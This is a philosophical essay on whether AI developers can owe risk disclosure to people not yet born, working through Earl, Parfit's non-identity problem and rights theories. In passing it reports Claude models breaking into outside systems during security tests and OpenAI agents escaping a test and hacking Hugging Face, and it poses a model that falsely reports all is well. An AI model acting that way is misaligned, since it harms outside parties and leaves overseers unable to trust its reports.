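# Whether AI developers can owe risk disclosure to future generations

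## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test what each model can do and how it tends to behave, investigate accidents, estimate how likely their models are to cause serious harm, and decide what to release. Much of what they learn stays inside the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks. People outside the company, including some not yet born, may therefore face a danger that someone inside has already measured.

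In autumn 2026, the evaluation group METR used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can read these conclusions but can't see most of the grounds for them, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

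Sometimes a developer is slow to learn of its own incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case, from January, only in August, in transcripts that it had held for about seven months and that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

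Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is the public, redacted version of its internal risk estimates. METR also saw a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

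The reasons for releasing or withholding a model are even harder to see from outside. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff disagree about whether to release such models at all, or even to train new ones. The article summarizes the dispute, but the evidence and the names remain with the companies.

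A developer that stays silent in this way is not necessarily acting in bad faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers may publish less about a system's risks so that criminals cannot use the information to break its safeguards. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. Anthropic gave a different reason for the redactions, which was that the missing material could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that withholding the text makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy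 by December 11, so that his committee could judge the risks to the country and its constituents.

Byrne's constituents are alive, and he can ask on their behalf. Suppose instead that a woman born in 2045 discovers that a developer knew in 2026 of a danger affecting her life and kept it quiet. She may well regret that, but the question is whether she also has a complaint, meaning that the company owed it to her to disclose the danger.

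### Three questions in one complaint

Her complaint depends on the answers to three separate questions: whether anyone can owe anything to people who are not yet born, whether anyone can owe them information in particular, and what a developer would have to do to meet such a duty.

The first is the oldest and remains open. Buchanan (2009), reviewing the literature in *What Do We Owe Future Generations?*, reports that most writers think future generations count, but that there is no universal agreement that the living owe them anything. Part of the difficulty is that relations between people who never live at the same time are so unlike ordinary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists several differences: such people do not cooperate or trade, only the earlier ones have power over the later ones, and what the earlier ones do affects which later ones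 are born. The last difference gives rise to the non-identity problem, which is that it is hard to say a choice made someone worse off if she would never have existed without it.

AI developers could have duties to future generations without owing them disclosure of risks. A factory owner, for example, may owe the people downstream clean water but not his laboratory notebooks, which are of little use to them as long as the water stays clean. If he has already polluted the river and cannot clean it, information may be the only useful thing he can still give them. So the case for a duty to disclose seems to depend on what else the person can still do.

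The third question is partly practical, and people have begun to answer it without addressing the other two. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of the models they use in-house. These reports are meant for today's public and regulators. Someone could adopt the whole list while believing that nobody owes the unborn anything. The same list may not serve a reader in 2045, who might care less about how a model was used than about why somebody thought the use acceptable.

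### Warnings, records and duties

A warning is a message meant to reach someone in time to avoid or reduce a harm, such as a notice telling hospitals to stop using a model that misreads dosages. A record is evidence kept so that later readers can find out what people knew, did and decided, whether or not it warns them of anything. Anthropic's transcript from January 2026 was a record, but it warned nobody until someone searched it. Disclosure is a wider term for making risk information available to others, whether through a warning, publication or a record opened later. If Anthropic gave Byrne's committee a confidential copy, that would be disclosure, even though the public would learn nothing from it.

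These are easy to confuse. In *Ethical Considerations for Developing Repository Warning Messages to the Future*, Van Luik, Klein and Sahd (2016) hold that the living should make an honest attempt to tell later people what a repository of buried nuclear waste contains, "and hence warn" them. That inference is reasonable for a waste site, because a person about to drill needs to know little more than what is buried there and what it does. Several hundred million transcripts would inform a later reader in some sense, but they would not warn her of anything unless somebody had first worked out what they meant.

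The form of disclosure also affects which objections apply. Material that could help a competitor in 2026 is unlikely to be much use to one in 2045, so Anthropic's objection to publishing now might not apply to a record sealed for twenty years. Some information hazards would remain, because a recipe for a pathogen could be as dangerous in 2045 as it is today.

Duties can be directed or undirected. A directed duty is owed to someone in particular, and breaking it wrongs that person. For example, a developer that promises a customer to report faults and then hides one has wronged the customer. Breaking an undirected duty is wrong but doesn't wrong anyone in particular. Someone who burns the only copy of a medieval chronicle may have acted badly even if no individual has grounds to complain.

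The phrase "what we owe our grandchildren" can mean a duty owed to future people (a directed duty) or a duty that only concerns them (an undirected one). Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* (1976) starts by assuming that nobody has obligations owed to future generations, and treats talk of such debts as metaphor or shorthand. We could still have serious duties concerning those generations, but the difference would affect what a woman born in 2045 could claim. If an AI developer broke a directed duty to her, the complaint is hers, and she might demand an explanation or an apology in her own name. If the duty was undirected, she can say that the company acted wrongly, as anyone else can.

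### Who counts as the future

"Future generations" is a loose phrase. Buchanan uses it to include generations already born, and he concedes that a generation has no clean boundary anyway, since people are born all the time and those born at the same moment do not die together. For most purposes he makes do with four rough groups, which Van Luik and colleagues repeat in their discussion of waste sites:

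- today's adults;
- today's children;
- people not yet born who will be born before everyone now living has died;
- people who will be born after everyone now living has died.

Future people, in the stricter sense needed here, are people not yet born who will in fact exist. Today's children are not among them.

The third group includes everyone born from now until some time in the next century, because a baby born this week may live for more than a hundred years. The woman born in 2045 is in this group, and when she is fifteen, an engineer who was thirty in 2026 will be sixty-four. She could question him, vote for a law that opens his former employer's files, or take the company to court if it still exists. The one-way power that makes duties to the distant future puzzling therefore does not last long between these two.

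This group matters most for AI because of when the dangers may arrive. Some observers expect them very soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read METR's findings as a sign that AI able to drive its own improvement might be less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. If he is thirty years too early, the harm would fall in the late 2050s, and everyone affected would be one of today's adults or children or a member of the third group. The fourth group will have no members until everyone now alive has died. By contrast, the safety calculations for the American nuclear waste repository that Van Luik and colleagues discuss run to 10,000 years, and nearly everyone they cover belongs to the fourth group.

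Philosophers have often had that more distant group in mind. Hubin deliberately sets overlapping generations aside to examine what justice requires toward people whose lives will not overlap with ours. An argument built for them may not apply to someone who will be in school while the people who tested the model are still working. But if the danger is close, today's adults and children are exposed to it too, and a developer that warned them properly might protect the woman born in 2045 without owing her anything.

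The fourth group remains relevant because some harms are slow and some predictions become safer the further ahead one looks. For example, a particular AI company is more likely to have closed or lost its files by 2150 than by 2045.

### Three cases and four views

What a developer should do also depends on how things turn out, and three invented cases cover most of the range.

In the first case, a developer's tests in 2026 show that under rare conditions a model reports that all is well when it is not. The company thinks the risk is small and releases the model. Others build on it, and in 2050 a model derived from it is helping to run an electricity grid when it fails in the same way. The woman born in 2045, now five years old, is in a hospital that loses power. A warning to the grid's operators could have prevented this, but she could not have used one herself. The person a warning protects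 may therefore not be the person who has to receive it.

In the second case, a model comes close to causing a disaster, staff stop it in time, and the company fixes the fault and tells no one. The woman born in 2045 grows up unharmed, but she and her contemporaries will decide how far to trust such companies without knowing about the near miss, and they may repeat the mistake. Real incidents tend to become known when they affect people outside the company. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, then asked the government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. If OpenAI had stopped its agents before the hack, she might never have had a reason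 to ask.

In the third case, the catastrophe kills everyone, say in 2040. The woman who would have been born in 2045 never exists, so she is not a future person and has no complaint. But children born between now and 2040 are future people, and they die with everyone else. A timely warning might have saved them, but no human would be left to read a record.

There are four competing views of what developers owe in such cases. The first is that nobody can owe a warning to people who are not yet born. The second is that developers can owe a warning to future people themselves, and wrong them by withholding it. The third is that developers have a duty that concerns future people, but owe it to the living or to no one in particular. The fourth is that developers owe future people protection from the danger, or a say in whether to risk it, and that a warning is no substitute for either.

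## The view that people not yet born cannot be owed a warning

People who hold this view can agree that a blackout in 2050 would be terrible and that a developer in 2026 would be wrong to risk causing one. They deny only that the developer owes anything to victims who are not yet born.

### Earl's paradox

Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, starts from three statements that each look true on their own:

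1. We have duties to future generations.
2. Future generations do not exist.
3. To have a duty to someone, that someone must exist.

The three claims cannot all be true, and Earl rejects the claim that we have duties to future generations. He makes the same argument separately about rights, because someone might think that we have duties to things without rights, such as the natural environment.

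Earl's main example is his own family. He has a five-year-old daughter, and he takes it as obvious that his duties to her reach eighty years ahead, such as a duty not to pollute the world she will live in at eighty-five. If she has a daughter herself, both women will be alive in 2091, and pollution will be equally bad for both. But only his daughter existed when Earl was writing, so he concludes that he has duties to her and none to his granddaughter, just as he has none to the sons he never had.

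Earl says he is writing about remote generations, whose lives do not overlap with ours. But his reasoning doesn't depend on how remote they are, and he notes that the same inconsistency arises for future people considered individually. His argument therefore also applies to the woman born in 2045, until she is born.

One reply is that future generations do exist. Eternalists think all times are equally real, so someone living in 2091 is as real as someone living today. Earl answers that this changes the meaning of "exist". He means that future generations do not exist at present, and an eternalist has to agree. That seems right, but the eternalist can then ask why existing at present should matter so much. The dispute is then about whether duties require existence.

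Earl also rejects the idea that future people already exist as potential people. When he wrote, he was under forty and potentially a man in his seventies, but cashiers did not owe him the tax discount that his state gives to older people.

Another suggestion is that a future generation is a set of unfilled offices, which exist now and will have occupants later. Earl allows that universities and nation-states may have some moral standing without being persons, but he finds it hard to believe that anyone has duties to something as abstract as a set of vacancies. Herstein (2009) is more sympathetic to a related idea. In *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, he considers whether those rights would belong to groups, individuals or types of people, and finds types the most promising. Safety notices already work in roughly this way, since a notice to "operators of this model"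 addresses a type of reader, and its writer need not know who the operators will be. Still, one can address a notice to a type of person without owing it to the type, so a sceptic could write such a notice and still deny that it is owed.

The other way out is to loosen the existence requirement and say that we can have duties to anyone who exists *or will exist*. Earl thinks this assumes what it is supposed to prove. He considers one possible argument for it, that an action matters morally only if it affects people who exist or will exist. He replies that one can accept this principle and still hold that we have duties *to* existing people only, because some duties are not owed to anyone. He is right that the looser requirement doesn't follow from the principle, but this doesn't show that the stricter one is true. He supports the stricter one mostly by appealing to how plausible it sounds.

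An example in Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* makes this view seem less plausible. Someone leaves a man-trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old child. Parfit thinks the landowner is obviously to blame, although the child did not exist when he set the trap. Earl could agree, and could add that the landowner wronged the child by leaving the trap in place once the child was alive. But if the landowner died before the child was conceived, Earl would have to say that he did something wrong but never wronged the child. The disagreement over Earl's paradox is almost entirely about whether to accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to drop the existence requirement.

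### Rights that nobody holds yet

An older argument, which Griffith calls the "nonexistence" argument in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, concerns rights in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by Richard De George, who wrote in 1981 that future generations "cannot now, therefore, be the present bearer or subject of anything", including rights. The encyclopedia attributes similar claims to Ruth Macklin and to Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek. The argument is narrower than Earl's, since someone could accept it and still believe that we have duties to future people who hold no corresponding rights.

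The claim that people not yet born have no rights now is hard to fault, unless one agrees with Floris (2026) that "expected persons" already have some. But to reach a conclusion about what developers may do, sceptics must also assume that only rights that exist today can limit what someone does today. Defenders of future rights reject that assumption, and say that an act in 2026 can violate a right that its holder will have only later.

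Sceptics can point to a gap in that reply. A duty and its matching right normally exist together. If the company has had a duty to the woman since 2026, and she acquires the right in 2045, then the duty exists for nineteen years without the right. Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, treats this kind of mismatch in time as a challenge to the nature of rights. The gap may not defeat the reply, but it is unclear who could release the company from its duty during those years, or hold the company to it.

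### Control and reciprocity

On the *will theory* of rights, which H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner defended, a person has a right only if she can control the duty that goes with it, by demanding that the other party perform it or by waiving it. A customer with a contract for fault reports, for example, can insist on getting them or tell the developer not to bother. People born after everyone now alive has died will never have such control over our duties, so Steiner concludes that they can't have rights against us.

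Will theory is less clear about the woman born in 2045. It rules out her having a right to disclosure in 2026, because she can't yet demand or waive it. But she will turn eighteen in 2063, and if the company and its files still exist, she could do either. The theory doesn't rule out her having a right then, when the company could fulfil its duty simply by giving her a file.

Many people reject the theory for a different reason. A baby cannot demand or waive anything either, but few of us would say that a baby had no rights in the matter if a faulty AI model gave it the wrong dose of a medicine. A will theorist may answer that parents exercise control on the baby's behalf, but then it is unclear why nobody could do the same for a baby due next year. The main rival is the *interest theory*, associated with Joseph Raz and Matthew Kramer, on which a right protects some interest of the person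 who holds it. On this theory, being able to demand or waive performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a right. Interest theorists therefore have no special difficulty with people who cannot yet speak for themselves, although they still need to answer De George's point about existence.

Another argument is that justice depends on reciprocity. We obey rules that protect other people and benefit when they do likewise, but people who do not exist yet cannot do the same for us. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, calls this the *mutuality problem*. It arises for theories that treat principles of justice as rules for dividing the benefits and burdens of cooperation.

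Cormack points out that how much people can cooperate depends on how far apart in time they live. Members of the same generation can usually help one another at the same time and in the same way. Members of overlapping generations can still cooperate, but they exchange different goods at different times, as when the young support retired people who once worked to support them. Cooperation is impossible only when lives do not overlap at all. The woman born in 2045 can reciprocate later, since she may one day pay taxes toward the pension of an engineer who tested the model in 2026.

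For more distant people, some philosophers appeal to *indirect reciprocity*, where we reciprocate what earlier generations gave us by passing something on to later ones. Gosseries, in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, includes it among the main approaches, and Cormack builds his solution on it. It suits disclosure rather well. An engineer who learned her trade from published accounts of old accidents cannot return the benefit to the people who wrote them, but she can write up her own accidents for later engineers.

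People in the distant future also have a little power over us. Cormack notes that they can honor the dead or damage their reputations, and continue or abandon their projects. A founder who hopes to be admired in 2150 depends on the people living then for her reputation, but this may give her a reason to destroy an embarrassing file rather than keep it.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, rejects the idea that morality covers only people who can reciprocate. He imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child can do nothing for him or to him, yet he has harmed the child. Parfit offers little argument beyond the example, but the example is strong. One might object that it is about injuring people, whereas a developer that stays silent merely fails to help. That would be true of a walker who noticed somebody else's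 glass and put up no sign. But a developer that released a faulty model is like the person who left the glass, and if it can no longer remove the danger, one would expect it at least to warn people.

### The non-identity problem

Even if all the arguments so far fail and people not yet born can have claims on us, sceptics can still ask whether the company made the woman worse off. This is their hardest argument to answer. According to *Harming Future Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schwartz mentioned the problem first, but most discussions start from Parfit.

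Parfit begins with the claim that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and you would never have existed. Even a few seconds' difference would almost certainly have meant a different sperm.

Large social choices change when children are conceived. The British miners' strike of 1974 caused television to close down an hour early, and Parfit says this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange program may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. These effects spread, since different children grow up to have different children of their own. Parfit thinks that a century or two after a big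 enough policy change, nobody alive would have been born without it. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

The last step concerns harm. Ordinarily, we harm someone only if we make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If a policy injures a woman who would never have existed without it, and her life is still worth living, the policy has not made her worse off, so it seems not to have harmed her.

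Parfit illustrates the difference with two stories about nuclear waste. In the first, a lazy technician does not check a buried tank, and two centuries later leaked radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, and they would have escaped harm, so his choice was worse for them. In the second, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it allows a somewhat higher standard of living, and a similar catastrophe follows two centuries later. These victims would never have been born under the safe policy, so the community's choice was worse for no one.

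Releasing an AI model looks more like choosing an energy policy. If many people use it, some will change jobs, move to another city, or stay up later as a result, and some will have children with people they would not otherwise have met. A developer accused of endangering someone born years later could reply that this person would not exist if the model had not been released.

How quickly a release would have this effect is partly a question of fact. In *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity* (2023), the philosopher Axel Gosseries responds to Filippo Magni, who thinks that a choice could change the identity of everyone only in the very remote future. Gosseries suspects that the problem extends further than Magni allows, and suggests that actuarial science might help to settle the question. *Intergenerational Justice Review* devoted a 2019 issue,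 *The scope of the non-identity problem*, to the extent of the problem. We can probably say only that any particular person born a few years after a release *may* owe her existence to it.

Parfit denies that a wrong must have a victim, so he can still object to the community's choice of the risky policy. He is inclined to think this objection is as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. He defends this by comparing two medical programs. Testing women during pregnancy would let 1,000 children a year avoid a disability they would otherwise have had. Testing women before they conceive, and advising some of them to wait, would lead to 1,000 healthy children being born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the disability. Only the pregnancy tests would make particular children better off, but Parfit judges the two programs equally worthwhile.

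If he is right, releasing a dangerous model may be just as wrong as it first appeared. The woman born in 2045 would then have a sound objection to what the company did, but she still couldn't claim that it had wronged her.

### A release in 2026 and a deletion in 2036

However, besides releasing a model, the company kept quiet about the risk, and at some point it may have destroyed the evidence. Each of these acts has its own date, and the non-identity problem does not affect them all equally.

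Suppose that in 2026 a developer releases a model even though its tests show that the model sometimes reports that all is well when it is not. In 2030 a couple conceive a daughter. In 2036 the developer deletes the only copy of the test file. In 2050 a model derived from the first one fails while running an electricity grid, and the daughter, now about nineteen, is seriously injured in the blackout.

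She may have no complaint of the ordinary kind about the release, because without it her parents might have conceived a different child or none. But she was already about five when the company deleted the file in 2036, so her conception could not have depended on the deletion. If the company had kept the file, and someone had read it and fixed the fault before 2050, the same woman would not have been injured. The deletion therefore left her worse off than she would otherwise have been, which the non-identity problem seemed to rule out.

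This depends on whether anyone would ever have opened the file. If not, deleting it made no difference to her, though it may still have been reckless. Somebody also has to show that the warning would have worked, which may be difficult once the file is gone.

The same reasoning applies to silence. A company can meet a duty to disclose a fault at any time until the harm happens, unlike a duty to attend a wedding, which can be met only on the day. So even if the company owed this woman nothing in 2026, one could say that its duty is renewed once she exists. If it still has the file then and stays silent, that later silence cannot have caused her to exist.

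Gosseries (2024), in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, describes a reply of this general kind as a "narrow path" through the overlap between generations. The reply reduces the reach of the non-identity problem, but he points out that it only supports duties toward generations that overlap with us. Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, think arguments from overlap can justify more than he allows.

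The limit shows up quickly if the couple conceive their daughter in 2040 instead.

| What the company does | Daughter conceived in 2030 | Daughter conceived in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model in 2026 | May be a condition of her existence | May be a condition of her existence |
| Deletes the file in 2036 | Cannot be a condition of her existence | Comes before her conception, so it might be |
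| Stays silent after 2040 | Cannot be a condition of her existence, but the company no longer has the file | Cannot be a condition of her existence, but the company no longer has the file |

The strength of the complaint held by the daughter conceived in 2040 depends on when somebody would have read the file. If it would have sat unopened on a server until 2045, keeping it would have changed almost nothing before 2040. Her parents would very probably still have conceived her, and the warning would have spared her the injury. In that case, the deletion resembles the technician's failure to check his tank. But if an auditor would have opened the file in 2037 and forced the company to recall a model that millions of people used every day, the recall would have disrupted all those lives, and she might well never have existed. So the sooner the warning would have worked, the weaker her complaint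 becomes. This is strange, and perhaps a reason to distrust the ordinary account of harm in cases like this.

Parfit thinks that when nobody can predict how a choice will affect who is born, we can usually ignore those effects and treat the choice as if the same people would exist either way. A deletion that no outsider notices seems to be such a choice. But this deals only with the non-identity problem. The second daughter does not exist in 2036, and Earl would still say that the company had no duty to her to keep the file.

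The woman born in 2045 is in the same position, because a company that deleted its file in 2036 did so before she was conceived. She could use the simpler reply only if the file survived until she existed, regardless of the retention period set by law. Deleting a file early can still make children who are already alive worse off in the ordinary way, if the file is evidence of a danger that could strike within their lifetimes, so companies have less reason to delete files early than her case might suggest.

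None of this refutes the sceptic. The first daughter has a good complaint because she was already five when the company deleted the file, and sceptics never denied that we have duties to living children.

### Harm without a comparison

Other replies to the non-identity problem change the account of harm, so that it no longer matters whether the person would have existed anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia favors a *threshold* account. On the usual accounts, harming someone means leaving her worse off than she was before, or worse off than she would have been had we not affected her. On the threshold account, we can harm someone by causing her to fall below some minimum standard of life, or to come into existence below it. The comparison is with how well off she ought to be, so she can have a complaint even if she would not have existed without the harmful act.

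If a safe hospital electricity supply is part of the minimum, the daughter conceived in 2040 can complain about the blackout. According to the encyclopedia, her complaint can be legitimate even if she is glad to be alive and does not wish the company had acted differently.

One awkward consequence of the threshold account is that a thief who steals a convertible from a very rich man does not harm him, because the man stays far above any sensible minimum. The encyclopedia's remedy is to count someone as harmed if she is either below the threshold or worse off than she would have been. Unruh, discussing Gosseries's book, reports Gosseries's more general worry that the threshold account fits only theories on which justice means everyone having enough. Many people think that an unequal distribution can be unjust even if everyone has enough, and a threshold won't capture that.

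The account also has trouble with disclosure. It explains why a blackout might wrong someone, but concealment may leave nobody below the threshold. After a near miss that nobody hears about, the woman born in 2045 may still grow up safe and comfortable. On this account, she has a complaint about the silence itself only if knowing about such dangers is part of the minimum that everyone should have. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

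Magni's simpler suggestion is to look for people who will exist whatever we do. Some of the children born in 2030 would presumably have been born with or without the release, and the company can harm those children in the ordinary way. It cannot identify them, but a public warning would reach everybody, so a duty owed to a few could protect all the others. Gosseries objects that this leaves out the reason we owe the others anything. He compares it to working out what we owe one racial group entirely from our duties to another. Members of the first group might get everything they should, but this would not explain why they were entitled to it.

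Gosseries himself would rather stop relying on harm. He argues that there can be "harmless wrongs", as when a generation takes more than its fair share without making any particular person worse off. Gheaus and Meijers think this has a serious theoretical drawback, and prefer to rely on overlapping lives because that reduces the need for claims about injustice without victims. Applying the idea to a test file would also take some work. Generations can share oil and clean water fairly or unfairly, but it is less clear that the same is true of information about a danger.

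### What sceptics can still ask of developers

People who hold this view can still require a good deal of disclosure, because many people who will be alive decades from now have already been born. If a developer should take reasonable steps to protect today's babies throughout their lives, it might have to warn regulators and hospitals now and keep its test files for about a century. That duty would cover a blackout in 2050 and any other danger that arises while today's children are still alive.

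Duties to living children may reach further still. Gheaus argues that because children grow up and raise children of their own, their existence affects what people alive now must leave behind. She thinks that in an imaginary world without children, a generation would breach no obligation of justice by using up everything and so ending human life. But a child in our world can reasonably want a world fit to be a parent in. If a developer left that child unable to find out which systems were safe for her future family, it would be failing someone who already exists.

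Earl adds duties owed to no one, such as the duty not to waste water. He accepts that it can be true today that an action will cause harm in the distant future, even if no victim exists yet. A sceptic could say the same about destroying the only evidence of a dangerous fault.

The disagreement would matter more if everyone now alive could agree to take the risk. Suppose a developer explained the fault to all living people, or to the parents of those too young to understand, and they all consented to the release and to the deletion of the file. The company would have kept its duties to the living, and on Earl's view it could have no duty to the woman born in 2045. Sceptics could still object that the company was doing something wrong, but not on her behalf.

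## The view that future people themselves can be owed a warning

People who hold this view say that the company would wrong the woman born in 2045 even if everyone now alive had consented, because they could not waive its duty to her. They have to explain how a company can have a duty to someone who does not exist yet, and why that duty would include disclosing anything. Philosophers have worked on the first question for decades, but the main defenders of such duties say little about disclosure.

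### Rights based on interests

Most defenders of this view start from the interest theory of rights. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, holds that someone has a right if some aspect of her well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding another person to be under a duty. She must also be the kind of being that can have rights. Apart from corporations and the like, this means her well-being must matter in itself, not only because it is good for something else. A gardener may have a duty to water the plants because he promised their owner, but the plants have no right to the water.

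For Raz, rights ground duties. One right can support many duties, and an old right can create a new duty when circumstances change. People had a right not to be carelessly injured long before anyone built an AI model. If AI models come to run electricity grids, the same right might support a duty to tell the grid's operators about a fault.

On Kramer's version, as Bowen (2022) explains in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, a duty need only serve the right-holder's interests, and those interests need not justify it. Suppose a law makes developers keep their test files so that investors can check the developers' claims. If the files also help to prevent blackouts, the people protected from blackouts could have a right to the files' preservation, even though the lawmakers never thought of those people. On Raz's version, they would have that right only if their own interests were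 weighty enough to justify the duty.

Kramer's later definition is based on what typically benefits a being *like* the right-holder. This works for people nobody can identify yet, but Bowen finds it unclear why a breach would wrong the right-holder in particular. Kramer's definition also helps only once we know that a duty exists. Since it is uncertain whether developers have such a duty, Raz's definition is more useful here.

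### Rights that begin after the duty

A woman born in 2045 has no interests in 2026. The usual reply to this objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Hoerster, is that she will have interests later, that those interests will determine her rights, and that an AI company's actions now can violate them.

This reply holds that a duty can exist before the matching right does, so it rejects what Gosseries (2008), in *On Future Generations' Future Rights*, calls the "obligation-right contemporaneity requirement". It still assumes that people have rights only when they exist. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, contrasts this reply with a bolder one, on which the rights of future people already exist. On the bolder reply, the duty and the right exist at the same time, but for some years nobody exists to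 hold the right.

Beckerman and Pasek test the idea with a bomb that someone plants to go off in two hundred years. They agree that the bomb would harm people but deny that it would violate their rights, since the victims did not exist when it was planted. Griffith answers that the victims have rights when the bomb explodes, and that planting it is part of what violates those rights. Griffith's answer seems the natural one in this case.

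Griffith's approach also helps explain how the woman could have a right in 2050 to a file that the company deleted in 2036. Some sceptics argue that nobody can have a right to something impossible to provide. On their view, if Billy destroys a toy, Tommy may be entitled to compensation but can no longer have a right to the toy itself. Griffith replies that what matters is whether the person with the duty could have met it at the time, and in 2036 the company could easily have kept the file.

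Some duties can only be met early. *Last Opportunities* points out that people must sometimes prepare to fulfil a right before its holder is born, because emissions can make a rise in sea level unavoidable centuries before it happens. Recording the reasons for releasing a model is a little similar, because staff can write them down in 2026 but may have forgotten them or died by 2045.

Campos objects that a right that does not exist yet cannot make a duty binding now. He imagines cans of baby food that only babies born years later will eat. He accepts that those babies are a good reason to regulate the food today, but denies that their later rights make the regulation binding. He is probably right, but a follower of Raz can say that the interests we foresee are enough to justify the duty. Schnueriger argues similarly in *Future people's rights* that both sides worry too much about what exists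 when, and that to ascribe a right to someone is to say that a duty has a certain kind of justification. Earl could still answer that a duty justified by a future person's interests is only a duty *about* her, not a duty owed to her, and a definition of rights will not settle that disagreement.

### Floris's expected persons

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, agrees that we have duties to future people, but thinks future rights cannot explain a wrong done now. In his example, we know that climate change will badly affect people in two thousand years. We could use our resources to limit the damage, but we spend them on trivial benefits for ourselves. A generation a century from now solves the problem, and the distant people are not harmed. Floris holds that we still wronged them at the moment we chose, because we ignored claims that should have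 constrained our choice.

Floris rejects two accounts of how we could act wrongly toward future people if their rights begin only when they exist. On the first, we act wrongly without wronging anyone at the time, which leaves out the people we ignored. On the second, we wrong them retroactively, once they exist and our choice affects them, which makes the wrong depend on events beyond our control.

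Some people will find retroactive wrongs tolerable, since a poisoner becomes a murderer only when his victim dies. But we would also say that he wronged his intended victim even if the poison failed, and Floris wants to be able to say the same about victims who are not born yet.

His solution is that future people already have moral status as *expected persons*, people who have "a sufficient degree of probability of existence". We therefore have duties to them and can wrong them now. He distinguishes them from potential persons, such as infants, who exist but have not yet developed certain capacities, and from merely possible persons, who could have existed but never will.

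Floris supports this with an analogy to the dead. When we respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, she has a claim on us although she no longer exists. Floris uses the analogy only to show that someone can have moral status without existing now, and it does seem to show that, if one thinks we owe the dead anything. But the dead once had lives and wishes, and Bowen's case for their rights rests on their own interests. The woman born in 2045 has not wished for anything yet. We can safely predict that she will not want to be injured, but it is harder to predict what she will want to know.

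Floris does not give expected persons all the rights of the living. For example, he thinks they have no present right against stigmatization, which happens between people who coexist. If the ancient Romans had called us undeserving beneficiaries of their institutions, we would probably still respect ourselves. Likewise, although nobody in 2026 can answer the woman's questions, somebody can keep a file for her.

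### Why their rights would be weaker

Floris also argues that the rights of expected persons are less stringent than ours. He reasons that the opportunity to educate underserved communities is valuable only for the sake of actually educating them, so the education is more valuable. Similarly, being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, so existing persons have a higher status. The difference is temporary, since once the woman exists she will have the same status we have now.

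Floris thinks that a distant person's interest in escaping severe harm can outweigh our trivial interests, even though our status is higher. But if the same resources could feed living people who would otherwise go hungry, and the interests were equally weighty, he would give priority to the living. By this reasoning, a developer could not justify deleting evidence of a serious danger just to save a little money on storage. It might be justified in withholding details that would let criminals attack hospitals today, even if somebody not yet born had an equally weighty interest in seeing those details.

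The step from derived value to weaker rights is doubtful. The five-year-old injured by the blackout of 2050 will by then be as much a person as anyone, and no longer an expected person. In a variant of Parfit's example, the landowner has set two man-traps and has time to remove only one before leaving the country for good. One will maim a living child tomorrow, and the other will maim a child in ten years who is not born yet. If both injuries are certain and equally bad, Floris's account favors the living child. He would have to explain why the other child's status today should reduce the weight of an injury she will suffer as a full person.

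### How likely, and who is wronged?

Floris gives no figure for a "sufficient" probability and leaves open whether status rises with probability or is equal for everyone above some threshold. These gaps hardly matter for the claim that *somebody* born in 2045 has rights now, because such people will very likely exist. They matter much more for any particular woman. If a few seconds' difference at conception would have produced someone else, the chance in 2026 that she will ever exist is close to zero, and she would fall below any sensible threshold.

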